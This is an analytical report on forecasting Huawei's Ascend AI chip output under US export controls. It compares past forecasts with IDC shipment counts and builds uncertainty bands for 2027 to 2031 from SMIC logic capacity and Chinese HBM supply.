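Here K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks, and the second from not knowing the trend exactly. For a three-year forecast based on five yearly changes, the terms are 3 and 1.8. With 36 yearly changes, the second term falls to 0.25. A forecaster with only a few years of data on SMIC's advanced processes is therefore much less certain of the trend than one studying an old industry.

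Farmer and Lafond compared the formula with 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because years of unusually slow progress tend to follow one another. The model fitted well once they added a term for this.

For DRAM, Farmer and Lafond estimate that the logarithm of unit cost fell by 0.45 a year, with a typical shock of 0.38. With the added term, the median forecast is a 74% fall in three years, and the 90% interval runs from a 94% fall to an 8% rise. They note that a few of their series record prices instead of costs. If the DRAM series is one of them, some of the spread comes from booms and busts in the memory market, and manufacturing costs fell more steadily than the series shows.

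Transistors were less erratic, and the same calculation gives a 90% interval of a factor of about 2.5 either side of the median. Transistor counts on processors are also fairly predictable. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods, describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted a trend to data from 1970 to 2014. Every value from 2014 to 2018 fell within their prediction interval. But the number of transistors on a chip doesn't measure how many chips are made.

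Lafond and colleagues gave Wright's law an advantage by supplying the true future output, but its forecasts were only slightly more accurate than the time trend's. For DRAM, the unexplained yearly variation was 0.383 with the time trend and 0.380 with Wright's law. The two methods performed similarly because output in most of the industries grew at a steady exponential rate.

Their DRAM series also implies a learning rate of about 38%, nearly twice Irwin and Klenow's 20%. The difference is probably because the longer series covers several chip generations, while Irwin and Klenow measured learning within each generation. A forecaster who applied 38% to one of CXMT's processes would be attributing gains from shrinking the memory cells to production experience.

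### Experts against models

Meng and colleagues compared expert and model forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. They produced the model forecasts from various past years, basing some on deployment and others on time. The models did better, and the experts' ranges were too narrow. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, one of the institutes involved, the models' 90% intervals contained the true cost much more often than the experts' did, and the models' medians were closer in five of the six cases.

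Six technologies is a small sample, and Meng and colleagues caution against assuming that models always beat experts. In five of the six cases, costs fell further than the median forecasts from both experts and models, probably because governments and markets pushed the technologies harder than expected. Farmer and Lafond found a weaker bias in the other direction, with progress slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond about 11 years.

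Export controls are also a structural change that past trends don't reflect, and it isn't obvious whether they raise or lower a factory's output. They cut the factory off from foreign knowledge, as Goldberg and colleagues' estimates suggest, but they also give it customers who can't buy elsewhere and a government willing to pay.

The way a forecaster models learning can affect a forecast as much as the learning rate does. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for making hydrogen from water, compared projections under different assumptions about which producers learn from one another. The projections differed materially even at the same learning rate. For China, a forecaster has to decide whether Hua Hong's wafers count towards SMIC's experience, and whether foreign 7 nm production does.

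### Why good cost forecasts don't give volumes

None of the four backtests predicts how many units a producer will make, and their samples leave out the cases most like a factory under sanctions. Nagy and colleagues write that their database has too few examples of output that didn't grow exponentially to distinguish Wright's law from a time trend. Lafond and colleagues dropped electric ranges because production hadn't grown. Farmer and Lafond removed 13 of their 66 technologies because costs weren't clearly falling, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen by about 13% a year. The reported accuracy therefore applies to products made in growing numbers at falling cost.

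Production growth was erratic in Lafond and colleagues' data. DRAM output grew by about 87% a year on average. If growth varied from year to year as much as it did in their sample, median output after three years would be about 6.5 times the starting level, with a 90% interval of 3.2 to 13 times. For wind turbines, the median is 2.7 times and the interval runs from about half to 14 times. Both calculations assume that the forecaster knows the average growth rate exactly, so the true ranges should be wider.

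Those industries could buy machines freely, and their growth rates show how much volume varies even without sanctions. Similarly, *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* notes that deployment projections for new technologies are often wrong, particularly in the early years, when forecasters have little data.

### The phone chip that officials didn't expect

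In October 2022, the United States restricted equipment for Chinese factories making logic chips at 14 or 16 nm and below. Although the threshold was a policy goal, many people in Washington treated it as a forecast of where China would be stuck. In August 2023, Huawei released a phone whose main processor SMIC had made on a 7 nm process. Three weeks later, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Congress that the government had no evidence China could make such chips at scale.

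TechInsights gave an early warning in July 2022, when it reported finding a 7 nm SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine. Mining chips are small and repetitive, so they tolerate defects better than phone processors do, and it was reasonable to doubt that the process was ready for harder products. But forecasters underestimated how quickly SMIC could move from a niche chip to a mass-market one.

A learning curve would not have helped much here, because it describes how fast yield improves after production starts, not when a company will start. Forecasts erred in the opposite direction for Intel's 10 nm process, which ramped up late, and GlobalFoundries' 7 nm process, which the company cancelled. The largest errors in both directions were about when production would start.

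Officials continued to underestimate output of the phone chips. In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the next commerce secretary, said that China still couldn't mass-produce advanced semiconductors and could make only about 200,000, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report. Bloomberg took this figure to include smartphone chips as well as AI chips. If so, it can't have been right, because Huawei had shipped 100 million products with its own processors by October 2026, an average of over 30 million a year since the 2023 phone.

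### Forecasts of Huawei's 2025 output

A week after Lutnick's remark, a Commerce Department official gave Congress the same number for Huawei's Ascend chips alone. Other forecasts ranged from 300,000 to more than 800,000.

The closest thing to a measured outcome is a count of shipments by IDC, a market research firm. *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a Reuters report on IDC's data, puts Huawei's 2025 shipments at about 812,000 AI chips, about half of the 1.65 million cards from all Chinese vendors. Alibaba's T-Head came second with about 265,000, and Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon each shipped about 116,000. Nvidia sold 2.2 million in China.

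| Source | Date | What it covers | Forecast | Compared with IDC's 812,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | Ascend production capacity | at most 200,000 | at least 75% lower |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, in McGuire | 2025 | Huawei AI chips | 300,000 to 400,000 | 51% to 63% lower |
| Mizuho, in TechNode | 2025 | Shipments of Ascend 910A, 910B and 910C | 700,000 | 14% lower |
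| *Wall Street Journal*, in TrendForce | by June 2025 | Deliveries of 910B and 910C | over 800,000 | about 1% lower |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | All Ascends | 805,000 | 1% lower |

IDC's figure is an estimate and may include Huawei's weaker cards. If it does, the number of 910-class accelerators was lower and the best forecasts were slightly too high. Epoch AI's later estimate of 800,000 suggests that IDC's figure is roughly the right size, though IDC, Epoch AI and the forecasters may have relied on some of the same contacts.

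The two best forecasts do not test a method for forecasting two or three years ahead, because both had good information about stock and orders. SMIC takes about eight months to make an Ascend, so everything that could become a finished chip in 2025 was already in a factory or a warehouse when Patel and colleagues published in September. The *Wall Street Journal* was reporting what Huawei was preparing to deliver.

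McGuire says SemiAnalysis estimated 200,000 to 300,000 finished accelerators for 2025. But the September 2025 article by SemiAnalysis's Patel and colleagues forecasts 805,000 for that year and gives a similar figure, 250,000 to 300,000, for 2026. McGuire may have confused the years or used another SemiAnalysis estimate. His own aggressive case of 800,000 almost exactly matched IDC's count.

### What the Commerce Department's figure measured

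At a House hearing on 12 June 2025, Representative Bill Huizenga asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export controls, whether Lutnick's figure of 200,000 was the government's formal estimate and whether it meant Huawei's chips or all Chinese AI chips. Kessler answered that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity" for the year would be "at or below 200,000", and that most or all of the chips would go to companies in China (Zafar, *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*).

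Later accounts dropped the word "capacity". Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that Huawei would be able to make just 200,000 AI chips, and McGuire cites the department as saying that China would make that many. Huawei could ship more chips than it had the capacity to produce, because it had a large stock to draw on. Kessler also warned Congress not to take too much comfort from the number, because China was spending heavily to catch up.

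Taken literally, though, the figure is too low even as an estimate of capacity. If each wafer held 80 dies, 30% of SMIC's dies worked and 80% of packages survived assembly, 200,000 Ascend 910Cs would need about 1,700 wafers a month. The lowest public estimate of China's advanced output is just under 20,000 wafers a month. Kessler's number makes more sense as an estimate of how many Ascends SMIC would actually make, given the wafers it had set aside for them. Kessler didn't publish the calculation, so this is a guess.

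### How many of the 2025 chips came from SMIC

Patel and colleagues say Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. TSMC made them for another customer, which news reports identified as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that has denied doing business with Huawei. The 910B uses one of these dies and the 910C uses two. Patel and colleagues call this stock a "die bank" and say Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without it.

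No source reports how the 2025 chips divided between TSMC and SMIC, but Patel and colleagues give enough numbers for a rough calculation. They expected 653,000 of the 805,000 Ascends in 2025 to be 910Cs, which have two dies each. If the rest were 910Bs, which have one, the finished chips would contain about 1.46 million dies. In 2024 Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends, mostly 910Bs. If a quarter were 910Cs, those chips contained about 630,000 dies. Neither total includes dies lost in packaging.

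Huawei therefore needed about 2.6 million dies for the Ascend chips it shipped over the two years, assuming an 80% packaging yield. TSMC's 2.9 million dies could have covered all of those shipments, so the totals alone don't prove that SMIC supplied any dies.

SMIC probably contributed dies, because Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to last until as late as June 2026. If TSMC supplied all the dies for 2024 and Huawei used the remaining TSMC dies evenly from January 2025 to the end of May 2026, SMIC would have had to supply the rest of the dies for 2025.

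| Assumption | SMIC's share of 2025 dies | Equivalent number of Ascends |
|---|---|---|
| 90% packaging yield | 4% | 35,000 |
| 80% packaging yield | 18% | 150,000 |
| 70% packaging yield | 32% | 260,000 |
| 80% packaging yield, and a fifth of the TSMC dies faulty | 41% | 330,000 |

SMIC's share would be smaller if Huawei used up the TSMC dies sooner, or if SMIC had made some of the 2024 chips and left more TSMC dies for 2025. It would be larger if Huawei saved the TSMC dies and used SMIC's first. A range from almost nothing to about two fifths seems fair, with a fifth as a reasonable middle estimate. This fits McGuire's view that most 910Bs and 910Cs contain TSMC dies, and a teardown that found TSMC dies in a 910C.

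The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 was badly wrong as a forecast of how many chips Huawei would ship, but it was close to the middle estimate of how many of those chips could have been made with SMIC dies. By this report's definition of domestic output, it may have been one of the better forecasts.

SMIC may also have made many dies that Huawei didn't turn into finished chips in 2025. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. But they also say in the same article that pairing all the available logic dies with memory would have raised Huawei's total only to 1.175 million. These figures conflict if the first covers SMIC alone, since the second should also include TSMC's dies. If the first figure is right, SMIC could already make far more than Commerce thought.

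### Yield, capacity and evasion in the 2025 errors

Mizuho's forecast is the only one in the table with a published yield, about 30% for the 910C. At that yield, 700,000 910Cs would need about 6,000 wafers a month, less than a third of the lowest capacity estimate. A customer with Huawei's priority could get that many wafers, although TechNode, relaying the bank's report, calls yield a key limit on shipments. Mizuho's total was close to the outcome, but TSMC probably made most of the dies, so the match doesn't show that the 30% yield was right.

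Errors in estimates of SMIC's total capacity also made no difference to how many Ascends Huawei could ship in 2025. In the middle case, SMIC supplied about 330,000 dies for chips finished that year. At a 40% yield, that took fewer than 900 wafers a month, or fewer than 1,800 at 20%. Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025 ranged from under 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month.

Evasion is enough to explain the whole gap of about 610,000 chips between Commerce's figure and the outcome. In the middle case, about 660,000 of the chips IDC counted used TSMC dies. Huawei also needed memory for those chips, and most of it was Samsung HBM shipped before the memory controls took full effect, which was more a loophole in the rules than evasion of them.

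The official figure for Ascend chips was off from actual shipments by a factor of four within the same year, mainly because it didn't count dies that had already crossed the border. The backtests include no comparable error. Nagy and colleagues expected their forecast of the cost of solar power to be off by a factor of two after 11 years.

Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has used shell companies to have TSMC make networking chips and data-centre processors, and this may still be happening. Every such chip leaves more of SMIC's wafers for Ascends, so a forecast could be right about SMIC's capacity and still underestimate accelerator output.

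The TSMC die episode could also recur with another customer. In a July 2026 letter to Kessler, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), a senator warned that a loophole in the rules for foundries was still open. The letter quoted a report that the loophole might be letting an unknown number of advanced chips reach China. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule tightened the foundry checks, but it can't recover dies that Chinese companies had already obtained.

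The forecasts had consequences before they had been tested. In December 2025, the House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about news reports that officials had considered estimates of Huawei's Ascend production capacity when deciding to allow H200 sales to China. Six months earlier, Lutnick's department had told Congress that this capacity was at most 200,000 chips. An estimate that combined SMIC's production with Huawei's stock of foreign parts would have overstated Huawei's manufacturing ability.

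### What SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026

Patel and colleagues forecast that, assuming no smuggling, China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than the 805,000 they expected for 2025. Summaries often leave out the assumption about smuggling.

Epoch AI's 2026 median of 1.5 million Ascend chips differs sharply from Patel and colleagues' forecast, mostly because it includes sources of memory that they had excluded.

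| Source of memory | Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 | Patel and colleagues in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 950DTs | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs |
| Foreign HBM left from the stockpile | 280,000 910Cs | Expected it to run out by the end of 2025 |
| Smuggled HBM | 150,000 910Cs and 80,000 950DTs | Assumed none |
| Slower memory | 750,000 950PRs | Judged it unsuitable for leading models |

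The two forecasts of Chinese HBM nearly agree, at least on the number of chips, and both now look too high. Because of delays at CXMT, almost none of its HBM3E will reach a finished accelerator before 2027. This is the clearest example of a forecast going wrong because of manufacturing learning, and the error was in the starting date, not the slope of the learning curve. Patel and colleagues had called their figure somewhat conservative and thought CXMT would probably be making the more advanced HBM3E in 2026.

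The forecasts' largest error was missing a design change. Huawei designed the 950PR to avoid a shortage, and a learning curve cannot predict that kind of decision. Nagy and colleagues backtested only technologies whose functional unit stayed the same, but a count of Ascend chips may not have a constant unit. A 950PR and a 910C each add one to the total, although they differ in computing power and memory.

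Estimates measured in computing power show a smaller rise. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June, cited IFP's estimate that Huawei would produce 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. IFP put American production at about 6.89 million B300-equivalents, so Huawei's would be roughly 70,000 to 140,000. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, that equals 470,000 to 930,000 Ascend 950s. The upper end is below Epoch AI's figure of 1.07 million 950s, which doesn't include 910Cs.

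A full-year count for 2026 may not appear until the spring of 2027, since IDC's figures for 2025 reached the press in April 2026. Patel and colleagues could still be right that output would fall. If Huawei ships only half of the 750,000 950PRs it planned, no 950DTs and all 430,000 of the 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate, its total will be 805,000, the same number they forecast for 2025. A shortfall of that size is possible, given how tight the 950PR's production schedule was. If many of the delayed chips ship in early 2027, a forecaster could be right about how many chips SMIC makes but wrong about how many Huawei ships in 2026.

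## Building a forecast with an uncertainty band

A forecast has to start by defining exactly what it counts. This example covers Huawei's domestic output of finished Ascend packages in calendar year 2027. It excludes chips from Cambricon and other designers, and any Ascend built with leftover TSMC dies.

### The logic route

Patel and colleagues put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 80,000 a year later, so 70,000 is a natural average for 2027. Suppose Ascends get 30% of those wafers, each wafer holds 143 dies of 400 mm², 40% of the dies work, and 75% of the two-die packages survive assembly:

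> 70,000 × 12 × 30% × 143 × 40% ÷ 2 × 75% ≈ 5.4 million

*华为43%，寒武11%*, a Chinese business article from TMTPost, gives Huawei 43% of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 and Cambricon 11%. This is roughly consistent with the 30% share if Huawei's 43% includes its phone processors, which have used 8,000 to 9,000 wafers a month, because a little under 30% then remains for Ascend chips. The Ascend share is the full 43% if that figure covers only AI chips.

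The 70,000 average doesn't account for SMIC's eight-month production cycle. Chips finished in 2027 come from wafers started between about May 2026 and April 2027, when capacity on the same projection averages 58,000 a month. That lowers the logic route's estimate to about 4.5 million. By early December 2026, SMIC had started seven of those twelve months of wafers, and it can't add many machines in the remaining five. Pan and Baptista (2026) report in *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027* that some of SMIC's equipment orders now take more than 24 months to arrive.

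### The memory route

If CXMT keeps to its projected schedule, about 385,000 of its HBM wafers count towards 2027. At a 25% overall yield, and with the 70% of CXMT's output and all of XMC's that Epoch AI assigns to it, Huawei would get about 4.8 million stacks:

> 4.8 million ÷ 4 stacks per 950DT × 75% packaging yield ≈ 0.9 million

The memory route is a sixth of the 5.4 million in the logic route, so it sets the total.

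### Which inputs move the answer

The table starts from the simple estimate of 5.4 million and varies one input at a time, keeping the rest at the values above. All routes and totals are in millions of packages.

| Input | Range | Logic route | Memory route | Finished packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC's advanced wafers per month | 20,000 to 80,000 | 1.5 to 6.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Share of wafers for Ascends | 27% to 43% | 4.9 to 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
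| Logic die yield | 26% to 58% | 3.5 to 7.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Logic die area | 480 to 400 mm² | 4.4 to 5.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Packaging yield | 70% to 90% | 5.0 to 6.5 | 0.8 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.1 |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 65% to 75% | 5.4 | 0.85 to 0.96 | 0.85 to 0.96 |
| CXMT's HBM wafers that count towards 2027 | 111,000 to 720,000 | 5.4 | 0.3 to 1.7 | 0.3 to 1.7 |
| Overall HBM yield | 7% to 50% | 5.4 | 0.25 to 1.8 | 0.25 to 1.8 |
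| HBM per accelerator | 288 to 96 GB | 2.7 to 5.4 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.9 |

Most of the ranges come from the sources in earlier sections. The lowest wafer figure is Morgan Stanley's for 2027, and the logic yields are the three-year table's values after one year of average learning. The low HBM wafer count assumes that CXMT runs a full year late, and the high one assumes that Borecraft's weakly sourced figure of 60,000 a month holds all year. The 7% yield applies if Reuters' figure of 20% covers only the stacking step.

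The range for HBM per accelerator reflects a design change midway through the forecast. The 950DT in Epoch AI's model has 96 GB, while the Ascend 960 has 288 GB, according to *Huawei* (2026), a short article on the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu. The 960 should also need about twice the logic silicon, since it doubles performance on the same SMIC process.

Three memory inputs can each change the forecast by a factor of three or more. None of the four inputs that affect only logic changes it on its own. Logic limits output only if all four are at their worst values together, which gives a forecast of 0.74 million packages.

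Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's capacity a pressing constraint, but they compare it with Chinese companies' ability to design chips, not with memory supply. Most of the 15 designers they describe have lower priority at SMIC than Huawei does.

### From one route to a full forecast

The 0.9 million figure is based on the assumption that CXMT is on schedule and excludes chips that don't use Chinese HBM, so it is not yet a forecast of Huawei's output.

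CXMT is late, and Downing found no Chinese company making HBM in volume in late November 2026. If CXMT's whole ramp runs six months behind the projection, about 235,000 wafers count towards 2027, enough for 550,000 950DTs. If it runs a year behind, the memory is enough for only 260,000. Six months is a reasonable central assumption, since limited production was due to begin by the end of 2026 and CXMT has plenty of DRAM wafers to divert once the process works. Smuggled memory might be enough for another 100,000 chips, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

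Huawei would then have enough HBM for about 650,000 950DTs, but it will start using some of that memory for the 960DT in early 2027. If it uses half the HBM for 960DTs, it would make 325,000 950DTs and about 110,000 960DTs, for a total of about 430,000 chips. The 960DT uses three times the memory for twice the computing power, so the switch would lower total computing power as well as the number of chips. Launching the 960DT earlier therefore wouldn't raise Huawei's total computing output while HBM is scarce, though the roadmap alone might suggest it would.

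The 950PR and the coming 960PR need a separate estimate because the 950PR, at least, doesn't depend on HBM. The only sourced number is the plan for 750,000 units of the 950PR in 2026. Some of those units will probably slip into 2027, and expensive memory will limit how many new ones are made, so 750,000 is a fair guess for 2027 too.

The central total is about 1.2 million packages, with computing power equal to roughly 650,000 H100s. At a 40% die yield, making them would take about 5,000 SMIC wafers a month, compared with some 17,000 available under the assumptions above.

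### How errors combine

Say that an input is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 if its 90% interval runs from the central value divided by 1.5 to the central value times 1.5. Because the inputs multiply, their logarithms add, and independent errors partly cancel:

> combined factor = exp(√[(ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + … + (ln fₙ)²])

If five inputs are each uncertain by a factor of 1.5 and their errors are independent, the combined uncertainty in log terms is √5 × 0.405, or 0.91, which is a factor of about 2.5. If all five errors always go in the same direction, the factor is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. A correlation of 0.3 between every pair gives about 3.8.

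Some of the errors in the inputs are probably correlated. A cut in foreign servicing would reduce both wafer starts and yields, and many public estimates of different inputs rely on the same few contacts. Other errors offset one another, such as when a factory gives up throughput to gain yield.

Taking the smaller of two uncertain routes adds a bias. If the logic and memory routes had the same median and independent errors, both would exceed that median only a quarter of the time, and the median of the smaller one would sit at the 29th percentile of each route. For routes uncertain by a factor of 2.5, that is about 26% below the shared median. The effect is small in 2027 because the routes are far apart, but it will grow as they converge.

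For 2027, reasonable uncertainty factors for the chips with HBM are 2 for the number of HBM wafers, 2 for HBM yield, 1.5 for memory per chip, 1.15 for packaging and 1.1 for Huawei's share. They combine to about 2.9, so the estimate of 430,000 chips could range from 150,000 to 1.25 million. A factor of 2 for the chips with slower memory gives a range of 375,000 to 1.5 million. If the two groups' errors are independent, the total has a median of about 1.25 million and a 90% interval of 0.7 to 2.3 million. The median is slightly above the sum of the two central estimates because multiplicative errors extend further above an estimate than below it.

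That interval is too narrow to publish. It assumes no correlation and that the model's structure is right, although the largest error in the forecasts for 2026 came from failing to anticipate a new kind of chip. The experts in Meng and colleagues' study of energy costs also gave ranges that were too narrow. Widening the interval to between 0.5 and 3 million allows for correlation and for errors in the model's structure.

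### Events that need their own forecasts

A forecaster can estimate the range for a yield or a wafer count from past factories and competing reports. There is no such record for a new export control or smuggling route, and including a guess about one in the yield range hides that guess from the reader. It is better to forecast output without the new control or route, then state how likely it is and how much it would change output.

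Most of 2027's logic wafers had already been started when the US rule of November 2026 arrived. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the rule as adding scrutiny to chip sales to third-party data centres, so it may increase demand for Ascends but barely affects how many Huawei can make. The servicing ban in the MATCH Act would matter more, but even if it cut SMIC's wafer starts by the 22% in the earlier example, the logic route would still give a far higher figure than the memory route. CXMT could protect its HBM lines by making less ordinary DRAM, since HBM takes only about a tenth of its wafers. The ban's effect in 2027 could therefore be close to zero, with much greater damage later.

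A new smuggling route could double the forecast. If one brought Huawei as many newer 24 GB stacks as the 7 million stacks Samsung rushed to China in late 2024, Huawei could make 1.3 million more 950DTs. Such routes can run for a long time before outsiders learn of them. When the November rule came out, the chairman of the House committee on China said it closed loopholes that China had been exploiting "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

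A redesign could raise or lower Huawei's output. If Huawei doubled its output of chips with slower memory, it would add 750,000 packages, and SMIC appears to have enough wafers for this. If Huawei put all of its HBM, rather than half, into 960DTs, it would make about 220,000 fewer chips.

A working Chinese EUV machine wouldn't raise AI chip output in 2027, because no factory could install it, develop a process and finish chips in time. It also wouldn't add to the memory supply.

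A 90% interval leaves a 5% chance that output will exceed its upper end. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of an event that would push output beyond that point, the upper end is too low. The forecaster should raise it or state that the interval assumes the event won't happen.

### Published intervals that look too narrow

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates the computing power China had already acquired, in H100-equivalents. Unusually, it gives a 90% interval for every part of the estimate.

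| Source of computing power | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk's interval for the total runs from close to the sum of the four low ends to close to the sum of the four high ends. Adding the ends this way is right only if all four errors go in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the interval would be roughly 2.2 to 4 million. The interval for the total is therefore cautious, even though some of the intervals for its parts look overconfident.

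ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 smuggling is 312,000 chips, with a range of 176,000 to 565,000, a factor of 1.8 either side. For 2024 it uses an estimate from CNAS, a Washington think tank, with a median of 140,000 and a range of 17,500 to 780,000. The 2025 range is much narrower, although smugglers were no easier to observe that year. ChinaTalk also reports that it raised its 2025 median by 30%, from 240,000, after prosecutors revealed a single $2.6 billion smuggling plot.

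The top of the range for Chinese-made chips is only 22% above the median. That is narrow for a total dominated by Huawei, since forecasts of Huawei's 2025 output differed by a factor of four. ChinaTalk argues that this part of the estimate is more reliable because it can draw on company reports. That is fair for the publicly listed designers, but the reports don't help with Huawei's unit counts.

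Patel and colleagues forecast 250,000 to 300,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026, a range that was clearly too narrow, since the likely outcome is close to zero. The Substrate's eightfold interval for 2026 looks about right. Epoch AI's interval for 2028 is also suitably wide. Its median estimate is that Nvidia will produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei can with Chinese HBM, and the gap is still more than 20 times at the extremes. This forecast covers only chips with Chinese HBM, though some people quote it as a forecast of everything Huawei will make.

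McGuire gives no interval for 2027, but his two cases can be compared with the band proposed here. If the errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, Huawei has about a 20% chance of reaching his median case of 2 million and about a 2% chance of reaching his aggressive case of 4 million.

### Bands for one, three and five years ahead

The band should widen with time, and Farmer and Lafond's formula for cost forecasts can be used to estimate how fast. Suppose half the squared error in the 2027 forecast comes from uncertainty about the present, such as CXMT's true yield, and half from changes during the year. At longer horizons, the first half stays the same while the second grows as the formula predicts for a trend based on five past yearly changes. An uncertainty factor of 2.5 at one year then becomes about 4.3 at three years and 7.2 at five.

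| Year | Median packages | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.25 million | 0.5 to 3 million |
| 2029 | 1.5 million | 0.35 to 6.5 million |
| 2031 | 2.5 million | 0.35 to 10 million |

The median forecast for 2029 is 1.5 million accelerators, a judgement based on estimates from memory supply and logic supply, which are much closer together than in 2027. If CXMT stays six months behind schedule but reaches an overall yield of 40%, it and XMC can supply Huawei with enough HBM for about 1.1 million accelerators with 288 GB each. If SMIC makes 80,000 wafers a month and 30% go to Ascends, that would be enough for 1.9 million Ascend 970s at a 40% die yield, but only 700,000 at the 14% yield a new N+4 process might start with. Total output in 2029 could therefore depend on how much SMIC improves its yield. The median is higher than the memory estimate to allow for smaller chips and chips with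 slower memory.

Huawei can choose to build a few large chips or many small ones, so total computing power should vary less than the number of chips. SMIC's long waits for equipment also narrow the uncertainty band a little. A machine ordered in December 2026 with a two-year delivery time can't contribute to finished chips until the second half of 2029, so orders SMIC has already placed will largely determine its capacity until then.

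The 2031 figure of 2.5 million chips is a little below Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, which works out to 3 to 4.5 million. The formula would put the upper end at 18 million, but making that many chips would take about 70,000 wafers a month, even with today's small dies. That is nearly all the advanced capacity Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have in 2027, so an upper end of 10 million is already generous.

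The design may also change more by 2031 than at any earlier point. Epoch AI reports that the first Ascend to use LogicFolding, Huawei's method of stacking logic dies, is due in 2030. If the factory can't test the dies before bonding them, then even with no bonding failures, only 12% of two-die stacks would work at the 35% yield in the 400 mm² example, compared with about half for phone-sized dies at a 70% yield. Yield learning could matter far more for that chip than for any current Ascend, so a forecaster should rebuild the model when the design is known instead of extending the 2027 version.

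### Which policy conclusions survive

Huawei will make far less computing power than Nvidia in 2027 across the whole band. At the upper end, 3 million Ascend 950s equal about 1.5 million H100s, or 7% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates for Nvidia in 2026. The percentage for 2027 should be lower because Nvidia's output is still growing. Even if memory were unlimited and Huawei made all 5.4 million chips in the logic route, its output would be only 12% of Nvidia's 2026 total.

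It is still fairly safe to conclude that Huawei will trail Nvidia by a wide margin in 2029. If Huawei made 6.5 million chips that year, each worth two H100s, its output would be 13% of the nearly 100 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. By 2031 the uncertainty band is too wide to rule out a much smaller gap. Even if Huawei's output stays far below Nvidia's, China could still have enough chips for a particular purpose, such as training one large model or running a military system.

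Memory will probably limit Huawei more than logic in 2027, since logic would be the tighter limit only if all four of its inputs were near their worst. The forecast can't show whether output will grow, because the 2027 band extends well below the 2026 level. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes about 830,000 Ascend 950s without the delayed Chinese HBM.

An export quota based on a unit forecast would be much harder to justify. Suppose officials let Nvidia sell China half as many H200s as Huawei makes Ascends, hoping to undercut Huawei without giving China much more computing power. The band implies a quota between 250,000 and 1.5 million, and the median gives 625,000. ChinaTalk counts an H200 as roughly one H100, so each imported chip would be worth about two Ascend 950s. If Huawei then made only 500,000 950s, the imports would provide about 2.5 times the computing power of its entire output.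 A quota measured in computing power and based on an audited count of past shipments would avoid both the forecast error and the mismatch between chips.

### Reporting and scoring the forecast

In 1951, American intelligence analysts told policymakers that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, asked the people who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The US intelligence community's current standards, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, give each verbal term a numerical range, so "likely" means 55% to 80%. Under the directive, analysts should also keep the probability of an event separate from their confidence in the evidence, and not put both in one sentence.

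Applied to Ascends, a usable statement would read:

As of December 2026, there is a 90% chance that Huawei will finish between 0.5 and 3 million Ascend packages with Chinese logic dies in 2027. The median forecast is 1.25 million. This assumes no new source of foreign HBM on the scale of late 2024. The evidence on memory yields is weak and comes mainly from anonymous sources.

The statement gives a date, a unit, a median, a range and a condition, and its last sentence covers the quality of the evidence separately. It also uses round numbers, whereas DIGITIMES's forecast of 2.123 million accelerators has four significant figures when even the first is uncertain.

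A forecaster should also decide in advance what will count as the outcome. IDC's figure for 2027 shipments should appear in the spring of 2028, but IDC doesn't publish how many chips contain Chinese logic dies. The forecaster can deal with this by publishing a second forecast for all Huawei AI chips shipped and scoring that one. Company announcements are usually a poor substitute for IDC's figures. AsiaOne reports that Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 of its linked systems, but Huawei didn't say how many chips they contained.

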